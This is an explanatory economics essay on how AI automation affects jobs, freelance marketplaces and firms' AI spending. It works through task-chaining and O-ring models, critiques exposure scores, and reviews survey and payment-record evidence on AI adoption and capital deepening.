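The four tasks are identical in the model, but the quality m that software needs before a task is worth automating depends on how many tasks the shop has already automated. The first is worth automating once m passes 0.42, where 1 is the quality the agent reaches in an hour, because the time it frees improves the other three. The last isn't worth automating until m passes 4, because the software then has to beat an agent who spends all four hours on it. If the shop compared software with the agent one task at a time, it would automate each task once m passed 1, which is the wrong threshold for three of the four.

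The table treats software as free. Suppose instead that it costs 1.4 per task, and that a dispute the agent settles by hand is worth 1. At m = 1, automating one task leaves the shop with 2.37 − 1.4 = 0.97, slightly less than the 1 it gets without automation. Automating two leaves it with 4 − 2.8 = 1.2. A shop that tried one tool at a time would therefore reject both, even though it would gain from using them together. As the software gradually improves, the shop buys nothing until m is just short of 1, then automates two tasks at once. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to adopt automation in such bundles even when its quality improves smoothly.

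Labour income can also rise. If the software is free, m = 2 and three tasks are automated, each hour the agent spends negotiating is worth 8. The whole four-hour dispute used to be worth 1. Negotiation has become a bottleneck task, one that people still do and that limits the value of the rest of the job. A good negotiator is therefore worth more as the software gets better at the other tasks.

All this depends on the freed time improving the remaining work. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can take more care over strategy. Negotiation may improve in the same way, but approving a refund probably won't. The shop could also keep quality the same. If software at m = 1 does two of the tasks, the agent can settle two disputes in four hours to the old standard, as in the earlier contractor's case with d = 0.5. The shop then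 needs half as many agents unless it has more disputes to settle.

### Chains of steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result, repeating this until the result is right. AI can also do several consecutive steps as a chain, with each step's output feeding the next, and a person then checks only the final result, however long the chain is. But every step has to succeed, so the expected time for a chain is the time needed to check its last step divided by the product of the success rates of all its steps.

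This can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that a person does better. The table applies one of their numerical examples to a damage claim, with times in minutes.

| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the records | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Decide who caused the damage | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Write up the claim | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

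If the shop considers each step separately, it leaves the first two to the agent and gives the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three as a chain, the agent checks only the finished write-up. The write-up is right about 26% of the time, so it takes 3.9 attempts on average, at four minutes each, for a total of 15.6 minutes. AI then decides who caused the damage, although it gets this wrong 70% of the time and the agent could do it faster. Keeping that step with the agent would break the chain, and someone would again have to spend 25 minutes gathering the records or checking them.

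The saving depends on a four-minute check of the write-up being enough to catch a mistake in the records. If the agent needed ten minutes because nobody had checked the earlier steps, the chain would take 39 minutes, longer than treating the steps separately. The model also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one more likely to fail. But AI that misreads a delivery note once may well misread it again, and retrying would then not help. Chains should therefore work best where a wrong result is easy to recognise at the end, as when a program fails its tests.

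The same model explains why improvements in AI may help a firm little for a long time and then suddenly help a lot. Consider only the last two steps, and let α measure the general quality of AI. Suppose the AI's success rate is α on the write-up and α¹¹ on deciding who caused the damage, which is much harder.

| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Agent does both steps | 14.0 |
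| 0.60 | AI does the write-up | 12.7 |
| 0.80 | AI does the write-up | 11.0 |
| 0.90 | AI does the write-up | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both as a chain | 7.4 |
| 1.00 | AI does both as a chain | 4.0 |

Raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 saves about half a minute, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 saves more than six minutes. The chain becomes the arrangement that takes the least time at about 0.92, and from then on every improvement applies to both steps. Demirer and colleagues relate this to the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity falls while a firm reorganises and then rises. Their model explains the delay before the rise but not the initial fall, because it includes no cost of reorganising.

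Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* gives another reason for delayed gains. Doing one task can make a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a group then adds little to output, because people keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest.

### Why adding up exposed tasks misleads

The most widely used exposure scores come from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse, then worked out how much of each occupation was exposed. By this measure, about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had half or more (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Exposure Scores*). The scores are a sensible way to find where AI might help. Using them to forecast job losses requires the further assumption that each exposed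 task reduces the labour needed by that task's share of the job, whatever happens to the other tasks.

An agent whose job is 75% exposed still works all four hours on the dispute. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores based on adding up tasks overstate displacement when the quality of one task affects the value of the others. This is true if firms use the freed time to improve the work, but not if they keep quality the same and have fewer people handle the same number of disputes.

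Scores that add up tasks also ignore their order. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, no chain is worthwhile, and people do everything in 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both as a chain and the total falls to about 24 minutes. Half the steps suit AI either way, so the score is the same. An earlier draft of the paper compares lecturing, where research, slides and examples are all part of the preparation, with tutoring, where the same activities are mixed in with questions from the student. The score can also be too low, since a step that AI does badly on its own may still be part of a chain.

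The number of tasks in a job also affects what AI can replace. Imas contrasts a management consultant, who has a high exposure score and seven or eight quite different tasks, with a long-haul truck driver, who has a lower score but mostly does one task, driving. Good enough self-driving software would remove most of the reason to employ the driver, while the consultant could spend more time with clients if AI took over some of the other tasks.

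Some of the problem lies in the scores themselves. Eloundou and colleagues warned that their results would be largely invalid if task lists describe most work poorly. Lund and colleagues report that Yin and co-authors applied the same scoring rules with three newer AI models and got average scores that differed 3.6-fold. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work. In both, the connections between tasks probably matter a great deal.

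### When AI reaches the last task

In the dispute, the last task stays with the agent until m passes 4. That threshold leaves out the agent's pay, which the shop saves only when software does everything. If the agent receives a share s of the value of the work, the shop keeps 4m³(1 − s) with an agent and m⁴ without one, so it replaces the agent once m passes 4(1 − s). This threshold is 2 for an agent who receives half the value and 3.5 for one who receives an eighth. If partial automation raises the agent's share, it also lowers the value of m at which the shop automates the whole job.

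Imas argues that firms should spend most heavily on automation when a job is already nearly automated. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. If it is the only task people still do, the firm can save the whole wage bill, but if nineteen others remain, it still has to employ someone. Workers in a nearly automated job could see their value rise for years and then lose the job quickly.

The threshold of 4 also assumes that software handles no more disputes than the agent would. At m = 1, four disputes settled by software alone are worth as much as one that the agent settles with two tasks automated. If software costs less than about a fourteenth of the agent's pay per task, the shop can get the same value for less money without the agent. This makes sense only where many adequate results can replace one excellent result, as in labelling photographs but not in surgery. Bottleneck tasks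 therefore protect workers best where customers can't accept more results in place of better ones.

*Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) describes the same change for a whole economy. As long as some tasks need people, the value of an extra worker grows at the same rate as output. Once computers can do every task, an extra worker is worth only the computing power that worker saves, and that amount stays constant however fast the economy grows. People could still find work, but it would add little to output.

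### Splitting the job between workers

So far the agent has done every task the software doesn't, but the shop might instead send all its negotiations to a few specialists. An agent whose strength was gathering records would then gain nothing from better software. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest of the job. According to Princeton's summary of a talk on this research, tasks can be hard to separate because they need close timing, because one may supply knowledge that helps with another, or because the firm may be able to judge only their combined result.

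In the model by Demirer and colleagues, firms that separate tasks lose time handing work over. A worker's hourly pay depends on all the skills the job requires, even during its easiest tasks. A university pays its professors the full rate while they wipe the board, because stopping the lecture to brief a lower-paid worker would cost more.

In one example, a process has three tasks. The first requires three units of skill, one hour of work and three hours to explain the result to the next worker. The other two need less skill and little or no time to hand over. Hiring a specialist for each task costs 18.5 in total. Hiring one worker for the first two tasks and a specialist for the third costs 18, so the first two tasks stay together.

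Suppose AI does most of the first task, leaving half an hour of checking that needs one unit of skill. The specialists and the combined job then both cost 10. If AI also writes good notes and cuts the handover from three hours to two, the specialists cost 9 and the combined job still costs 10, so the firm splits the job. With other numbers, AI would make broader jobs cheaper, and Demirer and colleagues do not predict in general which will happen.

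*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) also shows that automation can preserve the most expert job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. At the furniture shop, senior agents might still handle the negotiations but use AI to gather the records, leaving no work for the junior colleagues who used to gather them.

Radiology is the usual example of a job whose tasks are hard to separate. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, but according to the Princeton summary, radiology is among the best-paid medical specialties, with record hiring. In the summary's account, radiologists also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who knows of no specific task at which radiologists beat AI and suggests that describing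 jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete. That would be a problem for both theories, because each starts from a list of tasks or steps. But it seems at least as likely that the list of radiologists' tasks is too short, since comparisons between AI and radiologists tend to be about reading images.

### Who gets the gain

An agent whose work becomes more valuable doesn't automatically earn more. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per dispute, and automating two tasks at m = 1 raises the value of the work from 1 to 4. If many other people could negotiate equally well for 0.5, the shop doesn't need to raise the agent's pay. The agent's share then falls from a half to an eighth, and the rest goes to the shop, its software vendor or, if competition forces prices down, its customers. Pay is more likely to rise if few people can do the remaining tasks. Gans adds that wages become harder to predict once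 full automation is a credible threat, because the worker may contribute more while the firm also has a better alternative to employing them.

The size of the gain may depend on who receives it. The O-ring model assumes that agents put their freed hours into the remaining tasks, but an agent on flat pay has little reason to negotiate harder. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI to get through documentation and support tickets, then spends the saved time refining a tool they enjoy working on. Payroll records would show no change, and the employer might see little of the extra output.

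### Evidence from records of AI use

Demirer and colleagues tested their model on two sets of data. The first covers about 870 occupations in the O*NET catalogue. O*NET lists each occupation's tasks but not their order, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put the tasks in a plausible sequence. The second covers 525 business processes, such as procurement and order management, whose steps practitioners had already listed in order. The researchers identified the tasks people use AI for from an analysis of millions of conversations with Claude, and matched each business step to the most similar O*NET task.

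As the model predicts, steps done with AI tend to be next to each other. The average unbroken run of AI steps was 1.45 steps in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are higher than those from 1,000 random reshufflings of the same data, but still low enough to show that long runs are rare.

A task was also more likely to involve AI when the task next to it did. The difference was 11 percentage points in the baseline estimate, which accounts for whether the task is exposed to AI and how many tasks the occupation has. For comparison, AI does about 13% of all tasks in the data. The difference fell to between four and six points when the comparison was limited to tasks within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity. In those closer comparisons, whether AI did a task two places away made no clear difference.

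The evidence that scattered steps hold back AI use is mixed. In their first draft, from February 2026, Demirer and colleagues reported that occupations with more scattered exposed tasks used AI substantially less. In the October version, the estimates for occupations are close to zero and statistically insignificant, but the effect does appear in business processes. With the share of exposed steps held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in their measure of scatter was associated with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. They suggest that the effect appears in business processes because practitioners recorded the real order of the steps. That is plausible, but the matching is rough, and only 4% of the business steps count as done with AI.

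None of this shows that the effort of checking AI's work is the cause, and Demirer and colleagues say that their results are associations. Neighbouring tasks are often alike, so someone who uses AI to draft a report will probably use it to edit the report too, even if they check every sentence in between. The tests also treat steps that AI did alone the same as steps where it helped a person, although the two are labelled separately in the records of Claude conversations. A better test would record where people stop to check AI's work, and whether they do so less often as the models improve.

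The O-ring model seems to have been tested even less so far. Hampole and colleagues' finding that uneven exposure favours an occupation is consistent with it, but their data don't show whether workers spent the freed time on their other tasks or did those tasks better. Gans calls for records of how long workers spend on each task before and after their firm adopts AI, and measures of how well they do the remaining tasks.

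## What firms stop buying when they buy AI: evidence from outsourced work

Employers rarely record how long their staff spend on each task, but when a firm hires a freelancer to write a product description, it has a record of what it paid for that one task. Online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr match firms with freelancers for jobs like this. Their payment records and job posts are good evidence that firms buy less of some kinds of human work once AI can do it. They are much weaker evidence of how cheaply AI does that work, even though the best-known figure, three cents of AI for each dollar of freelance work, seems to measure exactly that.

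### Payments to freelancers and AI vendors

The three-cent figure comes from *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), which uses records of card payments and bills from Ramp customers between the third quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025. Ramp, a US company that helps firms manage their spending, employs Stevens. Every firm in the sample was paying for freelancers through a marketplace in early 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Stevens counted payments to seven marketplaces and to two AI vendors, OpenAI and Anthropic.

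Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the AI vendors' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

Other things changed over those years too, so Stevens used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed. Stevens measured exposure by the share of a firm's spending that went to marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, reasoning that firms with large freelance bills had more to gain from trying AI. By the third quarter of 2025, AI's share of spending had risen 0.8 percentage points more at the most exposed firms than at the least exposed, and the marketplaces' share had fallen 15 points more.

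Stevens estimates that the most exposed firms added about $0.03 of AI spending for each $1 they cut from marketplace spending. The figure for the next most exposed group is $0.30, and Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two. Even for the first group, the numbers don't quite match, since 0.8 divided by 15 is about $0.05 and the paper's claim of a "20 to 25x" saving implies $0.04 to $0.05.

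AI probably didn't cause all of the 15-point fall. Stevens identified the most exposed firms by their spending in a single quarter. Some of them may have been in the middle of an unusually big project then, so their freelance spending would have fallen anyway. These firms also spent a significantly higher share on marketplaces in late 2021 than in early 2022, so the decline may have begun before ChatGPT existed. If AI caused only half of the fall, the same rise in AI spending works out at about 11 cents per dollar.

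A share can also fall because total spending grows. If a start-up keeps paying freelancers $40,000 a year while its total spending doubles from $100,000 to $200,000, their share falls from 40% to 20%. Stevens finds that total spending on marketplaces has shrunk since the third quarter of 2024, so growth in other spending can't explain the whole decline, but that finding covers the whole sample, not the most exposed firms separately.

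### What the three cents measure

The estimate is a ratio of two differences:

**(extra rise in AI's share of spending) / (extra fall in the marketplaces' share of spending)**

"Extra" means compared with the least exposed firms, which also bought AI, so the calculation leaves out any rise in AI spending common to both groups. If AI's share rose by two percentage points at the least exposed firms, it rose by 2.8 points at the most exposed, or 19 cents of AI spending for each dollar cut from marketplaces. Some of that spending would have gone on work that freelancers never did. Across the whole sample, AI's share rose by about five and a half times as much as the marketplaces' share fell. That ratio doesn't measure what AI costs relative to a freelancer, and it is just as risky to read the three cents as a price.

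The three cents are also not an elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the amount of AI a firm uses relative to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. Estimating that requires separate data on prices and quantities, and Stevens has only spending, which is price multiplied by quantity. A low ratio could mean that AI is cheap, that firms no longer want the work, or that they have found cheaper freelancers.

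The figure looks most like c in the contractor's formula, the amount paid for AI per dollar of labour saved, but it omits several costs. Suppose the furniture shop used to pay freelancers $10,000 a year for 200 product descriptions and now pays $300 for AI, or three cents per dollar. An employee who earns $30 an hour writes the prompts and checks the results, which takes ten minutes longer per description than briefing and checking a freelancer did. The extra time costs $1,000 a year and raises the total to 13 cents per dollar.

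Suppose the shop has also stopped publishing half of its descriptions. AI then replaces only $5,000 of freelance work, at a cost of $300 for software and $500 for staff time, or 16 cents per dollar of work replaced. The other $5,000 is work the shop no longer buys from anyone. If an employee had taken over the writing without using AI, payments to freelancers would have fallen by the same amount, and the cost would have moved to the payroll.

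Stevens acknowledges that the data miss the cost of computing infrastructure and of engineers who build and maintain AI systems. The data also leave out AI from Google, Meta and Microsoft, because Stevens couldn't reliably identify payments for it. These omissions make AI look too cheap. If the most exposed firms used some of their extra AI for unrelated work, such as programming, that would make AI look too expensive.

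The payment records behind Ramp's *AI's first substitution* don't establish its conclusions that AI is an order of magnitude cheaper and that companies are keeping or reinvesting the savings. The records don't show what work the AI did, how good it was, or where the savings went. A tenfold saving is believable for a simple product description, given models' per-token prices.

### Which kinds of freelance work fell

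Four studies use marketplace records, which show the work itself, to compare jobs that language models do well with jobs where they help less, before and after ChatGPT's release: *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu); *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (Qiao and colleagues, 2023); *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025); and *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026).

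| Study | What it measures | Comparison group | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Posts for writing and coding jobs, within eight months of the release | Jobs that need manual-intensive skills | −21% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Translators' earnings from translation jobs | Freelancers in construction design | −29.7% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Posts for work that a non-expert could do with a language model, to September 2023 | Work where a language model gives limited help | −24% |
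| Siddiq and Zhang | Upwork contracts per freelancer in the most exposed category, to March 2026 | Freelancers in unexposed categories | −7.0% |

Teutloff and colleagues are also the source of the common claim, repeated in a review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, that demand for writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%. That range comes from estimates for particular kinds of work. Teutloff and colleagues sorted more than three million job posts into 116 groups by the skills that clients asked for, and used GPT-4o and their own judgment to label 12 groups as substitutable. Demand for blog writing fell by 20%, translation between Western European languages by 23%, writing about property by 52% and "about us" pages by 59%. The researchers warn that the estimates for single groups are less reliable than the average, because some groups were already on a different path and a few large changes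 will appear by chance.

All these figures are relative to other work, which was growing. Posts in the unaffected groups rose by 17%, so much of the 24% gap is growth that writers and translators missed out on. Teutloff and colleagues put the absolute fall at 7%, but they subtracted one percentage from the other, and compounding the two gives about 11%. The gap is also too wide if clients spent what they saved on writing on something in the comparison group, such as illustration, because the same money is then counted both as a loss for writing and as a gain for the comparison group.

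Still, the fall in job posts looks like a drop in client demand. It came mainly from jobs of three weeks or less. Applicants per post rose by about 22% relative to the unaffected groups, mostly because there were fewer posts to apply for. The average budget didn't clearly change.

Job posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled, and those for machine learning rose by about a quarter. Posts for fiction, editing and explainer video scripts held up. There was no clear overall change across the 59 groups where AI could speed up an expert but not replace one.

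Siddiq and Zhang's estimate is much smaller, partly because of what they measure. They followed 49,610 freelancers who had at least one contract in 2022 and still had a profile in March 2026, which leaves out anyone who gave up and closed their account. Because many quarterly contract counts were zero, they also added one to each count before taking logarithms, which makes a given percentage fall in contracts look smaller. Their study is more useful for showing how long the effect lasts. The gap reached 9.6% in the last four quarters, so the early losses were more than a passing reaction to a new product.

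They also found that clients in exposed categories moved towards cheaper freelancers and gave less weight to experience, education and reputation. They suggest that clients expect AI to even out the quality of the work. Some of the fall in spending that Stevens attributes to AI could therefore come from firms that still hire people but pay them less.

AI can reduce hiring on a marketplace without doing any of the work clients want. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) describes a tool Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023 that writes a freelancer's application at the click of a button. A client who receives forty polished applications may find it harder to tell who is good and may hire nobody. Teutloff and colleagues doubt that worse applicants explain their own findings, since clients can withhold payment for poor work.

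### The marketplaces since 2025

More recent figures suggest that small, simple jobs are disappearing while the remaining clients buy larger projects. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people use ChatGPT for with what clients request on Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall, and their share of all posts fell again over the following year. In that year, the share for video and animation rose by 1.4 percentage points and the share for mobile development rose by 2.3, while the share for web development fell by 2.0.

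Of 63 categories of work, 43 fit a simple pattern of substitution, losing share if people used ChatGPT relatively heavily for them or gaining share if use was light. Another 14 lost share despite relatively light use, and six gained share despite heavy use. The comparison is between categories, so it can't show whether any particular client replaced a freelancer with ChatGPT.

When clients asked for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output, their fixed budgets were about 52% higher than those in other posts in the same category and month. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, while the advertised hourly rate was only about 1.5% higher. Clients who want AI in a project thus seem to buy more labour at nearly the same price. Cheaper work may encourage more ambitious projects (an output effect), or ambitious projects may be more likely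 to need AI. The researchers present the results as descriptive. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both gain if customers believe that AI and freelancers go together.

The marketplaces' accounts show the same shift towards larger projects. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that Upwork's revenue fell by 2% in the second quarter of 2026, but spending per active client rose by 5% to a record $5,230 and spending on AI-related work grew by more than 22%. Fiverr did worse. Its revenue fell by 10% and it lost 700,000 active buyers in a year, leaving 2.7 million, although projects above $1,000 kept growing in programming, technology and design, according to *Fiverr二季营收下滑10%* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026) describes the company as turning to more complex projects.

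Fiverr's chief executive blames AI for the loss of simple writing and translation jobs, but has also described a fundamental upheaval in internet search, according to PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026). If fewer people find Fiverr through search engines, it loses buyers for every kind of work, including work that AI does badly. Company totals combine the effects of AI and search. The studies that compare categories of work can mostly separate them, unless writing and translation depended on search more than other work did.

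### Why freelancers come first, and what follows for employees

According to Ramp, freelancers feel the effect early because firms owe them no severance pay and can let their contracts expire. Freelance jobs are also usually well-defined tasks that need little knowledge of the firm. The client has already separated the task from everyone else's work and written a brief, which can serve as a first draft of a prompt.

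How a firm pays for work also affects how soon AI saves it money. In Siddiq and Zhang's data, 61% of Upwork contracts have a fixed price. If AI takes over 60 of the furniture shop's 200 descriptions, the freelance bill falls by 30% immediately. If the writer is instead an employee who spends 30% of the week on descriptions, the shop saves nothing on wages until it cuts the employee's hours, gives them other useful work or combines two jobs into one. The employee's other tasks may also be hard to separate from the writing.

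The size of the fall in freelance spending is therefore a poor guide to how many employees a firm will cut. Firms could even hire more employees as that spending falls. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that AI may make inexperienced staff productive enough that firms no longer need inexperienced freelancers. AI would then substitute for freelancers and complement employees. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* reports that firms on its platform that invested heavily in AI increased headcount by 10% over two years, so falling freelance spending and rising headcount can at least occur among the same platform's customers.

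The freelance results probably apply better to outside contractors, such as the one that answers the furniture shop's customers. The shop pays the contractor per resolved case and can leave when the contract ends. But the contractor's staff know the shop's products and refund rules, and replacing them with software would mean connecting it to the shop's order records, so the shop has more to lose by switching than it did with its product descriptions.

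## What firms spend on AI, and whether capital per worker rises

The firms in Ramp's records had all hired freelancers online, so their payments are a poor guide to what a typical firm spends on AI. Surveys of executives, which cover a wider range of firms, suggest that most firms now use AI for something, but the typical firm spends only a few hundred dollars per employee on it each year. More than half of that money goes on subscriptions, services and training.

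When firms bought computers in the 1990s, each employee had more equipment to work with. Economists call this rise in capital per worker capital deepening. Firms that adopt AI mostly rent it from technology companies, which own or lease the data centres. Capital per worker can therefore rise across the economy while hardly changing at the firms using AI. A large European study concludes that capital deepening has also occurred at these firms, but it doesn't measure their capital per worker.

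### Why surveys disagree about how many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau continually surveys firms on whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In 2026 roughly a fifth to a quarter of US firms had, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put the share at a quarter in December. Surveys of executives give much higher figures. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of US firms use AI, and *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (Chawla and Arnburg, 2026) cites about 70% across the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia.

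Much of the gap probably comes from what counts as use. Chawla and Arnburg analysed 314 responses to a December 2025 Bank of Canada survey on how much firms used AI to produce goods or deliver services. About 8% reported significant use, 21% moderate use, and 29% infrequent use or pilot projects. The share of firms "using AI" is therefore 8%, 29% or 58%, depending on which of these levels count. About 70% of the business leaders used AI themselves during a typical working week, so a survey that counts personal use will give a higher figure still.

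Surveys also differ in the size of the firms they reach. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues) found that 87% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 60% of the smallest firms. Firms with fewer than 20 employees make up about 91% of Canadian businesses, so a count that treats every firm equally mostly describes small ones. Surveys of executives often reach larger firms. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 US financial executives at firms with a median of 118 employees.

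| Survey | What counts as use | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, US, late 2026 | Used AI in the last two weeks | About 25% |
| Baslandze and colleagues, US, 2025 | Spent money on AI in the past year | 59% |
| Barrero and colleagues, US | Any use | 78% |
| Chawla and Arnburg, Canada, 2025 | Any use in operations, including pilots | 58% |
| Chawla and Arnburg, Canada, 2025 | Moderate or significant use in operations | 29% |
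| Ferrando and colleagues, euro area, 2025 | Any use, including experiments | 70% |
| Ferrando and colleagues, euro area, 2025 | Significant use | 7% |

The rows for moderate or significant use are the most informative about a firm's demand for labour, because a pilot project replaces little work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve review of the evidence, also concludes that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all.

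### What a typical firm spends

In March 2026 Barrero and colleagues asked US firms about their spending on AI, including software, subscriptions, hardware, training and support from IT staff. The average was $1,358 per employee in 2025, and firms expected it to reach $2,068 in 2026. Baslandze and colleagues give much lower figures for 2026 in *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"* (2026). The median was $357 per employee at firms with fewer than 500 workers and $258 at larger ones.

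The two surveys disagree less than these numbers suggest, because one reports an average and the other reports medians. More than half of the firms that Barrero and colleagues surveyed expected to spend $200 or less per employee, so the median in their survey is lower than either median from the financial executives. The top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800 per employee, which pulls up the average.

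The average also gives more weight to firms with more employees. Suppose nine furniture shops, each with 100 employees, spend $200 per employee on AI, and a retail chain with 900 employees spends $3,800 per employee. The median firm spends $200 per employee, and the simple average across the ten firms is $560. Weighted by employment, the average is $2,000, because the chain employs half of the workers.

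Even the weighted average depends on how researchers treat extreme answers. Barrero and colleagues capped the top 1% of answers, and without the cap the average for 2026 would be $3,108. Timing and wording may explain some of the remaining difference between the surveys. The financial executives answered a few months earlier, and their question didn't mention training or IT support.

AI is a small expense for most firms. A firm that spends $357 a year per employee spends about $30 a month on each, or one hour's pay for someone who earns $30 an hour. The median small firm expected to spend $12,500 in total in 2026 and the median large firm $300,000, although 14% of large firms expected to spend more than $5 million. Firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee on average, compared with nearly $900 in manufacturing.

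### Why rented AI doesn't count as capital

Baslandze and colleagues asked 183 of the executives how their firms would divide their AI spending in 2026.

| Type of spending | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions, services and training | 65% | 54% |
| Developing or customising their own systems | 24% | 31% |
| Hardware, such as servers | 7% | 13% |

Most of this spending is on rented AI or training, which firms record as running costs. Suppose the furniture shop can either buy a $12,000 server that lasts four years or pay $3,000 a year for a subscription that does the same work. Either way, it pays $12,000 over four years. The server adds $12,000 to the shop's capital and then loses value each year, while the subscription adds no capital. National accounts follow a similar rule. According to the appendix by Baslandze and colleagues, statisticians generally treat cloud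 subscriptions as intermediate inputs, meaning things a firm buys and uses up in production. They count hardware and software that a firm develops for itself as capital.

Large firms own more of their AI than small ones, but they also rent a lot. CFIB, an association of Canadian businesses, found that AI use was much more common than AI investment among the largest businesses in its surveys. CFIB suggests that these businesses may rely on subscriptions and tools they already have.

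### The case for capital deepening at European firms

The main evidence that capital per worker has risen at firms that adopt AI comes from Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues' *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026). They matched a yearly survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union (EU) and 800 in the United States to company accounts for 2019 to 2024. They counted a firm as an adopter if it used "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in at least part of its business. That definition is broad, and for most of the period firms could not yet buy AI based on modern language models.

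Productive firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so higher productivity among adopters could be a cause of adoption rather than an effect. To deal with this, Aldasoro and colleagues matched each EU firm with the five US firms in the same sector and size class that were most similar in investment per employee, recent innovation, use of bond or share issues, and whether managers formally tracked performance. If at least three of the five US firms used AI, they treated the EU firm as an adopter, whether or not it actually used AI. They reasoned that US firms' decisions don't depend on conditions in Europe.

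In one study, AI adoption raised labour productivity, measured as revenue per employee, by an estimated 4%. Employment was 1.2% lower, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the average wage was 3.3% higher. Productivity rose by about 8% at firms with at least 250 employees and 4% at those with 50 to 249, with no clear gain at smaller firms. The gain was also larger at firms that invested more in training or in software and data.

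The matching may not fully separate the effect of AI from that of other traits, such as good management. It pairs well-managed European firms with well-managed US firms, which are more likely to use AI, so if good management itself raises productivity, the estimated effect of AI includes some of that gain. The main regressions adjust for investment, profits, debt and total assets, but not for innovation or performance tracking, which both affected the matches. The 4% is therefore best read as the difference between firms that were likely to adopt AI and otherwise similar firms that weren't, and only part of it may be due to AI.

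Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening. They reason that each worker must have had more capital, because output per worker rose while employment didn't fall. But workers could also have produced more with the same capital.

### Splitting a productivity gain into its parts

Growth accounting, a standard method for finding the sources of growth, separates these two possibilities. It starts from a production function, an equation for how much a firm produces with given inputs: Y = A·K^α·L^(1 − α). Dividing by L and taking changes in logarithms gives

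**Δln(Y/L) = α·Δln(K/L) + ΔlnA**

where

- Y is output, which these studies mostly measure by revenue;
- L is labour, here the number of employees;
- K is capital, such as buildings, equipment and software the firm owns;
- α (alpha) is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1% and labour stays the same, usually set at about 0.3;
- A is total factor productivity (TFP), which covers whatever growth capital and labour don't explain;
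- Δln is a change in the natural logarithm, which for small changes is close to the percentage change.

The first term on the right is capital deepening, and the second is TFP growth. With α = 0.3, capital deepening could account for the whole 4% gain at European adopters only if their capital per worker had risen by about 13%. If capital per worker hadn't changed, TFP would have risen by 4%. Employment and output per worker would be the same in both cases.

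Aldasoro and colleagues don't estimate how adoption changed capital per worker, but some of their other results suggest a gain in total factor productivity (TFP). Their main regressions compare firms that had similar total assets a year earlier, which removes much of any existing difference in capital. Without the adjustments for assets and other finances, the productivity gap is nearly 16%. The gap that remains after those adjustments is closer to a TFP gain, although it could include the effect of capital that firms bought within the year.

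In their descriptive figures, adopters invested about 65% more per employee than other firms, which fits capital deepening. But adopters were also much larger, and fixed assets grew by an average of 13% a year in both groups. Aldasoro and colleagues also argue that adopters' higher rate of innovation supports capital deepening, but new products and processes are at least as likely to raise TFP. The company accounts include fixed assets and employment, so researchers could test for capital deepening directly by estimating how capital per worker changes after adoption.

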